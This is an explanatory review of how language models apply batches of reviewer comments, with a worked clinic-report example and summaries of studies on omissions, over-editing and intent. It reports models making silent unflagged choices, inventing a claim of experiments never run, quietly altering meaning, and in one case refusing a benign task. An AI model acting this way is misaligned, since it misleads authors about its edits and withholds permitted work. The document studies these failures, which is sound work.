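# Whether language models preserve a text's intent when they apply several reviewer comments at once

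## What does it mean to apply several comments and keep the author's intent?

When colleagues, editors or outside reviewers comment on a draft, the author revises it to address their requests. An author can now give this job to a large language model by supplying the draft and all the comments and asking for one revised text. The model then has to make the changes the comments call for and keep everything else the author means the text to say.

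*Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024) studies how scientists revise papers after peer review. It models the process as four linked documents: the draft, the review, the revised paper and a response that tells the reviewers what changed. One request can lead to several edits in different places, and authors make some edits that nobody requested. The requests are also often vague. Of those that the annotators classified, 28% gave a place in the paper and a clear instruction, 32.1% gave guidance without a place, and 39.8% only pointed to a weakness. So for about seven in ten requests, the reviser had to work out where the change belonged, and often what it should be.

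The scientists carried out more than half of the reviewers' explicit suggestions and a smaller share of the vaguer ones. When an author tells a model to apply the whole batch, the model is not free to choose among the comments. If it leaves one out, it should at least tell the author why.

### The clinic report

Suppose a health service has tried out text-message reminders, and an author has written this report of 77 words (a hyphenated word counts as one):

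> The text-message reminder service probably reduces missed appointments. Four clinics sent patients a text two days before each visit. Over six months, missed appointments fell from 12% to 9% of bookings. Each text costs 4p, and clinic staff found the system easy to use. Many patients replied with questions, and those who got no answer often missed their appointments. Adoption makes sense only if a nurse can answer replies. We recommend a second trial before any national rollout.

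Several reviewers, who have not seen one another's remarks, send back five requests:

- C1: Give the number of patients (1,840).
- C2: Make the first sentence more confident.
- C3: Make the first sentence more cautious, since only four clinics took part.
- C4: Write "non-attendance" for "missed appointments" throughout.
- C5: Add that reminder letters cost £5.

Each of these is a *comment*, a reviewer's request for a change to an existing text. The author passes them on with two *standing limits*, stated rules that apply to the whole revision. The new version may have at most 90 words, and the recommendation (the last sentence) must not change.

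The word limit leaves enough room for the edits. C4 saves one word in each of three places, C1 adds one word, and C5 adds about six. The report then has 81 words, which leaves nine to spare for the first sentence. But C2 and C3 are in *conflict*, meaning they cannot both be met, because the first sentence cannot become both more and less confident than "probably reduces". A request can also conflict with a standing limit, as it would if a reviewer asked for a different recommendation.

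Comments can be hard to satisfy together without conflicting. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle contradictory instructions, and its annotators checked that each pair of instructions indisputably conflicted. Asking for an email that is both 150 to 200 words long and "brief" did not qualify, because "brief" has no fixed length. By the same standard, the 90-word limit does not conflict with C5 and only requires the reviser to be concise.

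### Wording, purpose and intent

A model can follow the wording of a comment and still miss the reviewer's purpose. In C5, the reviewer asks for a fact about letters, presumably to compare them with the 4p text message, though the reviewer doesn't say so. A model that adds "Reminder letters cost £5" after the recommendation, at the very end of the report, follows the wording but loses the comparison.

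The difference between a comment's wording and its purpose also matters for the conflict between C2 and C3. C3's reviewer gave a reason, the small number of clinics, but C2's reviewer gave none. C2's reviewer may only have disliked the word "probably", and might accept "In four clinics, non-attendance fell after the reminders began", which states the result without hedging and makes clear how narrow the evidence is. If the reviewer instead wanted a firm claim that the service works, this compromise fails. The comment doesn't show which reading is right, so the model can write the compromise but should tell the author that it has done so and why.

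The *author's intent* is the claims, stance, conditions and purpose that the author wants the text to keep, whether or not they appear in the request. In the clinic report, the author supports adoption only if a nurse can answer replies, and the report gives the reason in the sentence before. The reviser must keep that condition even though no comment addresses it and neither standing limit protects it.

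AI companies' guidance for their models addresses much of this question. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals and from "background desiderata", the standards a user might never think to mention. The nurse condition fits this last category well. In one of the constitution's examples, someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want radical changes, so a model that alters the substance has interpreted the request too liberally. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, 27 October version) likewise tells models to consider intent and context along with the literal wording, to try to detect conflicts that nobody has pointed out, and to say explicitly when they cannot fulfil an instruction.

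The same guidance helps decide whose wishes count. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a document that a user shares as information, and OpenAI gives quoted text no authority unless an instruction with authority delegates it. Reviewers' comments usually reach a model this way, as text the author has pasted in. They have authority because the author asked the model to apply them. So when a comment conflicts with the author's intent, the decision seems to belong to the author. But this doesn't rank C2 above C3. OpenAI's rule that a later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank doesn't apply, because both comments arrive in a single message from one person.

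A model may fail to follow this guidance. Intent is also hard to infer from a text. Liu and Litman (2026), in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, attribute this difficulty to the way several intentions get entangled in one revision. In their example from a collection of real edits, a writer changes "complex language understanding" to "understanding of complex domain-specific language". The edit is labelled as a change of meaning, although it looks like polish.

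### A faulty revision

Now suppose the model returns the following text, with no note to the author:

> The text-message reminder service clearly reduces non-attendance. Four clinics sent 1,840 patients a text two days before each visit. Over a period of six months, non-attendance fell from 12% to 9% of all bookings, which is an encouraging result. Each text costs 4p, against £5 for a reminder letter, and clinic staff found the system easy to use. A large number of patients replied with questions, and unanswered replies often ended in missed appointments. Adoption makes sense, ideally where a nurse can answer replies. The potential benefits for patients and for clinics are therefore considerable. We recommend a second trial before any national rollout.

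The model's revision reads smoothly, and an author in a hurry might accept it. We have to examine each edit to see what the model did. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why writers make changes, defines an edit as a single coherent change that inserts, deletes or substitutes a piece of text. By that definition, the model made ten edits.

| Edit | Draft | Revision | Serves | Failure |
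| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "probably" | "clearly" | C2 | Unflagged conflict with C3 |
| 2 | "missed appointments", first sentence | "non-attendance" | C4 | Part of a partial application |
| 3 | (no number) | "1,840" | C1 | None |
| 4 | "Over six months" | "Over a period of six months" | Nothing | Over-editing |
| 5 | "missed appointments", third sentence | "non-attendance" | C4 | Part of a partial application |
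| 6 | (nothing) | "which is an encouraging result" | Nothing | Over-editing |
| 7 | (nothing) | "against £5 for a reminder letter" | C5 | None |
| 8 | "Many" | "A large number of" | Nothing | Over-editing |
| 9 | "only if" | "ideally where" | Nothing | Over-editing that weakens a condition |
| 10 | (nothing) | The sentence on "potential benefits" | Nothing | Over-editing |

None of the ten edits addresses C3. A comment that leaves no trace in the revised text is an *omission*. C3 is also one side of an *unflagged conflict*, a conflict that the model settles without telling the user. The unflagged conflict is the worse fault here. Once the model had chosen "clearly", it could not also apply C3, and an author might have agreed with that choice. But the author never learns that the model made a choice, or that a reviewer thought four clinics too few to support even the weaker sentence in the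 draft.

C4 is a *partial application*, meaning that the model carried out the comment only in some places, or only in wording, and so did not achieve its purpose. The reviewer presumably wanted the report to use only the approved term. The model carried out two thirds of C4, which left the report less consistent than if it had ignored the comment. The draft used one term throughout, but the revision uses two, and a reader may wonder whether "non-attendance" and "missed appointments" are separate measures.

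The score in a case like this depends on whether one counts requirements or the places to be changed. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of whether models can anticipate users' edit requests, uses an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades another model's output) to break each request into requirements, each with a target and a change. "Make it shorter" is one requirement, while a request for Australian addresses, no numbering and 100 entries is three. C4 would be a single requirement whose target is every occurrence of the phrase, and the revision fails it. Counting each occurrence separately would give the revision two out of three.

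*Over-editing* means making changes that no comment asked for and that no requested change makes necessary. A writer who turns one patient into several must also change the verb, so changing the verb is not over-editing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, study over-editing in computer code, where it is easier to identify. They plant a small bug in a working program, so they know the smallest repair in advance. In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both versions passed the same five tests. Even in code, though, some large edits are justified. A blinded audit of 100 heavily rewritten repairs found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases that the auditors could decide, and valid alternative fixes in the rest. Judgements about prose will be even less certain, because prose rarely has a single smallest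 repair.

The five unrequested edits in the clinic report vary in severity. Edits 4 and 8 are padding. Edits 6 and 10 add praise that the author did not write, and push the report towards adoption. Only edit 9 does serious harm, although it replaces just two words. It changes having a nurse from a condition of adoption to a preference, so a clinic with no nurse to spare could now cite the report in favour of buying the service. Researchers who sort edits by purpose would class edit 9 as a change of meaning and the padding as surface changes, but a count of altered words would rank edit 9 well below edit 10.

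Real models have made errors of this kind. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested AI assistants on spreadsheets, slides and documents. They contrast over-editing with under-editing, which leaves some required updates undone. A single output can do both. In one task, an assistant called WorkBuddy had to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It did so, but also removed the prerequisite of a compliant invoice, which was supposed to stay. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models students' essays on self-driving cars together with an expert's feedback. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". Told to correct only grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". This reversed the student's comparison,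 although the sentence still ended by saying that America was not ready.

The revision meets one of the two standing limits, since it keeps the recommendation word for word. It breaks the other because, at 104 words, it is 14 over the word limit. The five unrequested edits caused this by adding 22 words, and without them the text would have had 82. Neither result shows what happened to the nurse condition.

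Two measures quantify much of this. *Edit recall* is the share of required changes that the model made, and *edit precision* is the share of the model's changes that the task required. Both are needed because a model that rewrites everything may have high recall, and one that fixes only a single comma on request has perfect precision.

### Experiments on parts of the task

No published experiment appears to combine an existing text, several comments, some of them conflicting, and a check on whether the revision kept the author's intent. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It rebuilds 380 rounds of review from the archives of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which comments on companies' filings before the companies sell shares to the public. One AI agent writes comments on a filing and another revises it. The median task has four comments to find, and 62.7%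 of the comments contain more than one requirement.

With GPT-6.1 Sol in both roles, and before any learning from earlier cases, the revising agent met 68.5% of the requirements in the relevant comments it received. It fully resolved only 51.8% of the comments, since a comment counts as resolved only if every requirement is met. A promise in the covering reply does not count if the requested change is missing from the filing. Zhang and colleagues also classify unsupported new claims and damage to sound text as harmful edits, but not unmet requests by themselves. By that division, the lost C3 is an unmet request and the weakened nurse condition is a harmful edit. The figures are limited evidence on the clinic author's problem because an AI wrote the comments, a model graded the results without a measured comparison with human graders, and the test did not cover contradictory comments.

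Other experiments fill gaps in this one but leave out parts of the task that it covers. Abdulhai and colleagues used human drafts and human feedback, but their models were small and newer ones have since overtaken them. In the study by He and colleagues, the contradictions are in requests for new texts, so there is no earlier draft whose meaning a model could damage. Zhu and colleagues work only with code. Multiplying the failure rates from such studies would not give a valid rate for the whole task, because the failures are not independent. In the clinic report, for example, the model broke the word limit by over-editing and lost C3 by carrying out C2.

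## Are comments left out when there are many of them?

A model that handles single comments well can still miss one in a long list. Suppose it applies each comment successfully with probability p, independently of the others. It then applies all n comments successfully with probability p^n. At p = 0.95, it completes a batch of five 77% of the time, but a batch of ten only 60%. To complete a batch of ten 90% of the time, it would have to apply each comment successfully about 99% of the time.

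In those batches of ten, the model still meets 9.5 requests on average, so its *per-request rate*, the share of individual requests it meets, is 95%. For the same answers, the *all-met rate*, the share that meet every request, is 60%. An author deciding whether to check a revision needs the all-met rate, but many experiments report only the per-request rate.

Real batches of reviewer comments are fairly short. In one sample of *Nature Communications* papers, reviewers raised 8,790 concerns over 847 rounds of revision, or about ten per round. Since a comment can contain several requirements, results for roughly five to twenty requests matter most to authors.

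### Why comments are not independent

Comments differ in difficulty, and one hard comment can sharply lower the chance that a model satisfies all of them. If a model satisfies each of nine comments with probability 0.99 and a tenth with probability 0.59, it satisfies 95% of comments on average but satisfies all ten only 54% of the time.

Failures can also have a common cause. In the clinic report, C2, C3 and part of C4 all concern the first sentence, so a model that skips that sentence misses all of them. Such clustering concentrates failures in fewer answers, so the all-met rate is higher than p^n. Conflicts between comments lower the rate. No revision can meet both C2 and C3, so the all-met rate for that batch is zero for any model. The value of p may also fall as the list grows, in which case a rate measured on single comments is too high for longer lists.

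Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the assumption that constraints fail independently. She asked 15 models for short texts that met between one and 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a forbidden letter or a list of required words, and used programs to check the answers. For each pair of constraints, she measured how much the two tended to fail together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The average was 0.067. Only pairs that depended on the same feature of the text, such as its number of sentences, had values near 0.5.

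That result seems to support p^n only for combinations that some text could satisfy, because Vasileva had removed the rest. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, left them in because nobody screens real prompts for them. As they stacked up to 20 instructions, the per-request rate fell from about 96% for a single instruction to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

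Some of that loss was unavoidable. In one set of eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to use JSON, a rigid data format, which made four others impossible to follow, including those for a section heading and a closing summary line. Of the 231 pairs of instructions that Anand and Chattaraj tested, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. They also report that about 12% of the remaining pairs succeeded together less often than the individual success rates predict, although their confidence interval for that figure, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain it. Reviewers don't check their comments for conflicts with one another's either, so in this respect a real batch of comments is closer to Anand and Chattaraj's stacks of instructions than to Vasileva's.

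### Results for up to twenty requests

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of having many instructions from the effect of conflicts between them. Its ManyIFEval test adds one to ten compatible instructions, on features such as keywords, length, bullet points and punctuation, to the same 216 writing tasks. GPT-4o followed all the instructions in 57% of its responses when there were five and 21% when there were ten.

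Accumulation explains only part of this fall. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, quotes GPT-4o's per-request rates from the same experiment, which were 94% with one instruction and 85% with ten. If the rate had stayed at 94%, the formula shows that accumulation alone would have lowered the all-met rate to 54% at ten instructions. At 85%, the formula gives 20%, almost exactly what Harada and colleagues measured. The rest of the fall came from the model following each instruction less often when it had nine others to follow.

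Harada and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, in which each added instruction multiplies the odds of meeting them all by the same factor. That factor is about 0.73 for a curve through GPT-4o's rates at five and ten instructions. Using only the number of instructions, the regression predicted how often models would meet every instruction in new combinations, with an error of about 10%. When fitted to results for one to nine instructions, it predicted the rate at ten to within three percentage points on average. The pattern may be this regular partly because Harada and colleagues dropped instructions that models rarely followed even alone. A batch of reviewer comments that mixes a spelling correction with a request for a new argument might not follow the same pattern.

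Models meet every constraint at similar rates in tests with more realistic material. Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes AgentIF, which uses instructions from real applications of AI agents, with an average of 11.9 constraints each. The best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, would score about the same.

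Newer models did not score clearly higher in Vasileva's experiment, but its constraints were different and often harder. The all-met rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Averaged over all the models, the per-request rate at eight constraints was 41% and the all-met rate was 5.7%. The formula p^n should not be applied to an average like this. It would give less than 0.1% here, and the gap probably arises because the average mixes strong models that satisfy many whole sets with weak ones that satisfy almost none.

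The type of constraint made a large difference. Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time across all set sizes. For required words, the figures were 98% and 80%. Compliance generally fell most for constraints that a model had to track throughout its answer. In the clinic report, C1 only requires the model to insert a number, whereas C4 and the 90-word limit apply to the whole text, so C4 and the limit would probably fail first in a longer batch.

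Running the same batch again has limited benefit. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. The improvement was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to repeat their failures. Vasileva also raised Claude Opus 4.7's output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), which moved the model from tenth place to second. An author with a long document could therefore lose comments to an output limit and mistakenly blame the number of comments.

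### Hundreds of keywords

When lists are much longer, models can run out of capacity and leave instructions out. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing between 10 and 500 exact keywords. They tested 20 models five times at each list length. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the keywords when given 500.

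Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Some models are nearly perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorate. Others lose accuracy at a steady rate. The weakest models decline steeply from the start, then level off at around 7% to 15% accuracy. The table shows the share of keywords that one model of each type included.

| Model | Shape of decline | 10 keywords | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
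| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, high reasoning effort | Threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

At ten keywords, the length of a typical review, every model included at least 92%. The shapes only separate later.

When models failed on long keyword lists, they mostly omitted a keyword rather than using a variant of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". At 500 keywords, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every such variant, and o3 made about six. The test's design contributes to this result, because there are few ways to partly include a word. A comment that asks for a better explanation of the method can be partly applied in many more ways, so these ratios probably don't carry over to reviews.

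Most models' reports stayed coherent as the list grew, so the omissions were not apparent from the prose. Other tests also found that models kept doing the main task about as well while following fewer of the added requirements. In Harada and colleagues' programming test, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable while compliance with style rules fell. *SciIF* (2026), a test with scientific problems, found that compliance dropped steeply for nearly all models between two and five constraints, while the correctness of their answers changed much less. An author who judges a revision by how well it reads would therefore miss most omissions.

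The IFScale scores are now out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, reran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It reproduced the old results on three of the original models, then found that newer models could include all 500 keywords, so it had to lengthen the list to make them fail. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the keywords on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750. Some failures also became easier to notice. On very long lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and explained that it could not finish the report, and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the task, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter.

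GPT-5.5 can include thousands of keywords but fails half the time to meet seven of Vasileva's constraints at once. This is partly because a keyword can go almost anywhere and rarely interferes with the next one, while an exact sentence count restricts everything else in the text. The two tests also use different measures. A report with 99% of 5,000 keywords still lacks 50 of them and would count as a failure under the all-met rate.

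The same caution applies to a 2026 experiment in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. According to Kutomanov's summary, by 80 rules almost every answer from every model broke at least one rule, whatever the format of the list. But a model that met each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect answer less than 2% of the time, so the result is compatible with only a few violations per answer.

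### Changing words in an existing text

In all these experiments, the model writes new text. Kutomanov's own experiment, from October 2026, is the closest to editing. It consists entirely of requests like C4 in the clinic report, which is to replace one term with another throughout. Under the rule "lake -> stone", for example, the model must replace every "lake" with "stone" and leave all other words alone. The texts are meaningless strings of short nouns, between 20 and 10,240 words long, so a program can work out the single right answer. Kutomanov sent 2,958 of these tasks, with up to 256 rules each, to GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024.

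The model could apply about 37 or 38 rules at once and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov calls this number the model's instruction capacity. But at that accuracy, if each rule applied once and the errors were independent, the model would get all 37 right in only 15% of texts.

Capacity also depended on density, the share of distinct words in the text that had to change. When every word had to change, capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right in a text with eight distinct words and nearly all of them right in a text with 64, although the second text was longer. By analogy, ten comments spread over a long paper should be easier to apply than ten comments on one paragraph.

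Longer texts caused a different kind of error. In 995 of the 2,958 tasks, the model lost its place in the text and skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end. Each doubling of the text's length multiplied the odds of this by about 11. For texts of the same length and density, the number of rules made no difference. The overall share of about a third would be a poor estimate for ordinary documents, because many of Kutomanov's tasks were extreme. But comments can be left out this way even when the list is short, since a model that stops early cannot apply a comment on the last page.

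It is unclear how far this result applies to a current model editing a real text. Kutomanov measured one old model, so the number 37 can't be used as a guide without comparable figures for newer ones. The test text also had no meaning, so it contained no claims or conditions to damage. Replacing a noun in it never required a change to the next sentence, whereas a reviewer's correction to a real text often does.

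### Does the order of the comments matter?

Models tend to follow later requests less reliably when the list is long. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared error rates in the first and last thirds of keyword lists. The difference was largest at around 150 to 200 keywords and shrank at 300 or more, when models were dropping words from every part of the list. In Kutomanov's experiment, accuracy was about the same for each of the first eight rules, but the odds of a correct replacement for rules 65 to 128 were about a third of those for the first rule.

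On short lists, position seems to have little effect. Vasileva shuffled lists of up to 12 constraints and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether it was met. However, *Deconstructing instruction-following*, which tested five models with up to 20 constraints, found that compliance varied significantly with position. In older experiments that Kutomanov reviews, GPT-4 favoured required words near the start of a list, while Llama 3 8B favoured those near the end. An author with ten compatible comments therefore has little reason to spend time ordering them, and no single ordering rule would suit every model.

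### From new texts to revisions

Revising should be easier than these tests in some ways. Most comments affect one passage, while many of the constraints in the experiments apply to the whole output. The reviser can also copy most of the draft unchanged, and Kutomanov's results suggest that sparse changes reduce accuracy only slightly.

In other ways, revising should be harder than writing a new report. A reviser has to work with the claims already in the text, whereas a model writing a new report can choose content that suits the instructions, such as a paragraph invented to fit an awkward keyword. A reviser also has to find the right place for each change. Most of the review requests classified in *Re3* left this at least partly to the author. The tests above don't measure how well a model finds the right place, because their instructions specify exactly what to do.

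A test can supply an existing text without measuring whether the model preserves its intent. *LiveBench* (2024) gives the model a newspaper article and several instructions, and has it paraphrase, simplify or summarise the article, or write a story based on it. It scores the answers only on whether they follow the instructions, so a paraphrase that reversed the article's main claim could get full marks.

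*FilingLoop* tested actual revisions with a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which fully resolved only about half of the relevant comments it received, although the median task had just four to find. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of comments, so their study can't show how much a longer list would lower that share. But the older GPT-5.5 could already keep track of thousands of keywords, so GPT-6.1 Sol is unlikely to have lost track of four comments. More likely, the comments themselves were hard to satisfy.

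## When a comment is applied, is its point fully met?

A comment can visibly change a text without being fully met. GPT-6.1 Sol probably applied many of the comments in *FilingLoop* only partly, since it met a larger share of the individual requirements than of the whole comments. Partial application takes three main forms, any of which could occur in the clinic report.

- The model follows the wording and misses the purpose. Suppose a reviewer writes that the report should make the nurse's role clear, and the model adds "The nurse would have a clear role in the service." This repeats the reviewer's words without describing the role.
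- The model makes a change in one place but not in others that depend on it. Suppose a reviewer points out that the 9% is a typing error for 12%. The model corrects the third sentence to say that missed appointments stayed at 12%, but the first sentence still says that the service probably reduces them.
- The model answers a request for evidence with prose. Suppose a reviewer asks whether missed appointments also fell at clinics that sent no texts. The draft has no such figure, so the model adds "A comparison with other clinics would be valuable."

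### Following the wording but missing the purpose

D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *ARIES*, compared GPT-4's responses to reviewers with those of the papers' human authors. To do this, they had to work out which edits each comment had led to. They took computer science papers from OpenReview, which publishes peer reviews and successive drafts. In 42 reviews, annotators marked 196 comments that stated or implied a request. An expert then used the authors' replies to the reviewers to match each comment to the paragraphs the authors had changed because of it. This produced 85 comments with matching edits, averaging 2.1 edits each.

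Matching by hand was slow, so D'Arcy and colleagues also wrote a program to do it. Authors often quote a comment in their reply and then describe the change in much the same words they use in the paper. The program used this overlap to match 3,892 more comments with edits. The researchers checked 50 matches and found 46 correct, but on the hand-labelled papers the program found only 2% of the expert's matches.

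When GPT-4 had to match comments to edits itself, it scored 27 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a human expert scored 71. Many of its errors came from relying on shared words. In 40% of the wrong matches the researchers examined, the edit used similar words to the comment but did not address it. GPT-4 could also miss a match when the words differed, for example when authors answered a request for implementation details by adding a link to their code.

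For the main comparison, GPT-4 received the paper and one comment at a time, and wrote edits for the 85 comments. Two judges then compared its edits with the authors' edits.

| Feature of the edit | GPT-4 | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does exactly what the comment asks | 94% | 68% |
| Reuses the comment's wording | 48% | 4% |
| Promises to deal with the point later or elsewhere | 21% | 6% |
| Contains technical details | 38% | 53% |

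GPT-4's 94% is not necessarily a success, because doing exactly what a comment asks is not always right. One reviewer asked whether the authors were using too much of their data for training. The authors kept their method and added that the split was a standard one. GPT-4 almost never defended a paper like this. The real difference between GPT-4 and human authors may be larger than the table shows, because authors who disagree with a comment often leave the paper unchanged and explain why in their reply to the reviewer. If an author asks a model to apply a batch of comments and one is mistaken, a model that always complies will put the mistake into the text.

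The reuse of wording is better evidence that GPT-4 missed the purpose of comments. D'Arcy and colleagues observed that its edits often read like separate replies to the reviewer, while the papers' authors worked their changes into the surrounding argument. But when a comment needed no new information, the judges rated GPT-4's edit more thorough in 31% of cases and the authors' edit more thorough in 19%. The judges knew which edits came from GPT-4, and they did not assess whether the edits were correct. GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

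A model can also miss the purpose by changing too little. Liu and Litman trained three small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on human writers' drafts and revisions, with each revision labeled by purpose, such as clarity, fluency or a change of meaning. When asked to revise a whole text for several purposes at once, the models revised more conservatively than human writers. In a news report about a factory fire, a model asked to improve clarity and fluency corrected the typo "facory" but left "the fire was broken out", which the human editor had fixed. A student's essay needed relevant evidence and explanations of how the evidence supported its claims, but the model hardly changed it.

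Liu and Litman suggest that the models had difficulty finding the sentences that needed work and choosing whether to add, delete or modify text. This seems plausible, since a request for "clarity" doesn't identify which sentences are unclear. Many reviewer comments are just as vague. However, this part of the study relies on a few examples and doesn't compare revisions of the same text for one purpose and for several, so it can't show that the number of purposes made the models cautious. Larger models may also behave differently.

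Some automatic scores make this kind of failure hard to notice. Liu and Litman used GLEU, which measures how closely a revision overlaps with a human one. On the student essays, the Llama 3.1 8B model trained with their method scored 63.7, while an unchanged draft scored 80.6 because most of a human revision is identical to the draft.

### Changes that must spread through a document

A reviewer usually comments on one passage, but the change may affect other passages. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new figure caption that makes a distant paragraph wrong, because the paragraph mentions "the linear scaling shown in the figure". A search for the figure's number would not find that paragraph.

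LEDGER is a system that tracks such links. It divides a document into units, such as sections, paragraphs and figures, and uses a language model to map how they depend on one another. Two units are linked if one explicitly refers to the other or would be incomplete or ambiguous without it. The map also records which section contains each unit and which units discuss similar topics. When a user requests an edit, LEDGER gives the editing model the target passage and the passages most closely linked to it. After the edit, LEDGER checks for broken references, inconsistent terms and passages that no longer fit together.

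Wang and colleagues tested six models, from the Claude 4.5 generation and the GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 generations, on 1,900 editing tasks. The models averaged 56.6% on consistency when they received the full document and 76.5% with LEDGER. The share of edits that passed every criterion rose from 41% to 78%. Reorganising a document was the hardest task. LEDGER scored 54% for consistency on moving or renumbering sections, compared with 86% on updating cross-references.

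The full-document score probably underestimates what a model can do, because the model could read everything but could change only the target section. Some of LEDGER's advantage may come from this restriction. But when Wang and colleagues gave LEDGER's model the full document instead of selected passages and left the rest of the system unchanged, consistency fell from 76% to 68%. This suggests that pointing a model to the affected passages helps it more than having it read everything.

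The consistency scores came from programs that checked whether references led to existing targets, terms matched and section numbers were in order. Such programs could detect the mixture of "non-attendance" and "missed appointments" in the clinic report, but not that the first sentence lost its support when 9% became 12%, because every term and reference would still be correct. The study is therefore better evidence of whether a document's structure survives an edit than of whether its argument remains sound.

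### Requests for missing evidence

Many comments require information that the draft doesn't contain. In ARIES, 49% of the 85 comments could not be answered from the paper and general knowledge alone. For these, the judges rated the authors' edits as more thorough in 40% of cases and GPT-4's in 19%. For the other comments, they rated GPT-4's edits as more thorough more often than the authors'.

GPT-4's edits show two ways of responding to a request for results without having any. When a reviewer asked how a method would perform on another task, GPT-4 wrote that this was beyond the scope of the paper and left it to future work. When another reviewer asked for tests with more natural disturbances, such as blurred images, GPT-4 wrote "we also investigate their performance with respect to more natural perturbations". It had no evidence of such tests, so an author who overlooked the sentence would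 publish a false claim. The prompt allowed GPT-4 to use placeholders or make up missing details, so this example doesn't show how often a model would invent an experiment when told not to.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had language models write 100 papers, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22 of them too low for acceptance. DeepSeek-V3 revised these 22 to address the reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed the new versions. GPT-5 sorted the original comments into 133 that the new reviews repeated and 117 that they did not. Of the repeated comments, 56 asked for things that editing the text could not supply, such as comparisons with other methods or tests on new models.

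For the 117 comments that the reviewer did not repeat, two of the researchers separately compared the relevant passages before and after revision. They agreed that 81 of the issues (69%) had improved. In the other 36 cases, at least one of them saw no improvement. An author who asks an AI reviewer to check a revision therefore can't assume that a problem is gone just because the reviewer no longer mentions it.

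Li and colleagues also report that 81 of 174 issues (46.55%) improved, after excluding 56 that editing could not solve. But their counts leave 194 issues, which makes the share 42%. Either figure could be too low, because the researchers did not check the 77 repeated comments that editing could have addressed. "Improved" is a weaker standard than "fully met", though. The papers are also a poor test of whether a revision respects the evidence, because the models predicted the experimental results instead of running experiments.

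When evidence is missing, a model can narrow the claim instead of inventing support. *Science or Slop?* (2026), a study of low-quality writing in AI-generated papers, instructs its editing model to do this: "if evidence is missing, narrow the claim instead." Narrowing is often the honest response, but it changes what the author claims, and recent models differ greatly in how much they narrow claims.

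In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each model review 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, then revise each paragraph to address its own review without adding new experiments or results. After one revision, GPT-5.5 had retracted 11% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18% and GPT-6 Astra 25%. Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. One paper's authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", and a model revised the paragraph to say that they did not claim this. A language model classified the claims, and other classifiers agreed only moderately on which ones counted as retracted, so the differences between the models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

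Some of these retreats are justified. In a related test, Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. Two PhD students checked 58 claims, most of which the classifier had marked as retracted, against the full papers. Both found that the model had changed 48 of them. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper were warranted, and all four changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary.

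The model may have made the unnecessary changes partly because it could read so little of the text. In one paper, the researchers wrote that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more, and their readability scores confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra received only one paragraph, without those scores, and wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". An author can reduce this risk by supplying the whole document and any relevant data. The author should still approve each narrowed claim, because a reviewer who asks for more evidence may not want a weaker conclusion.

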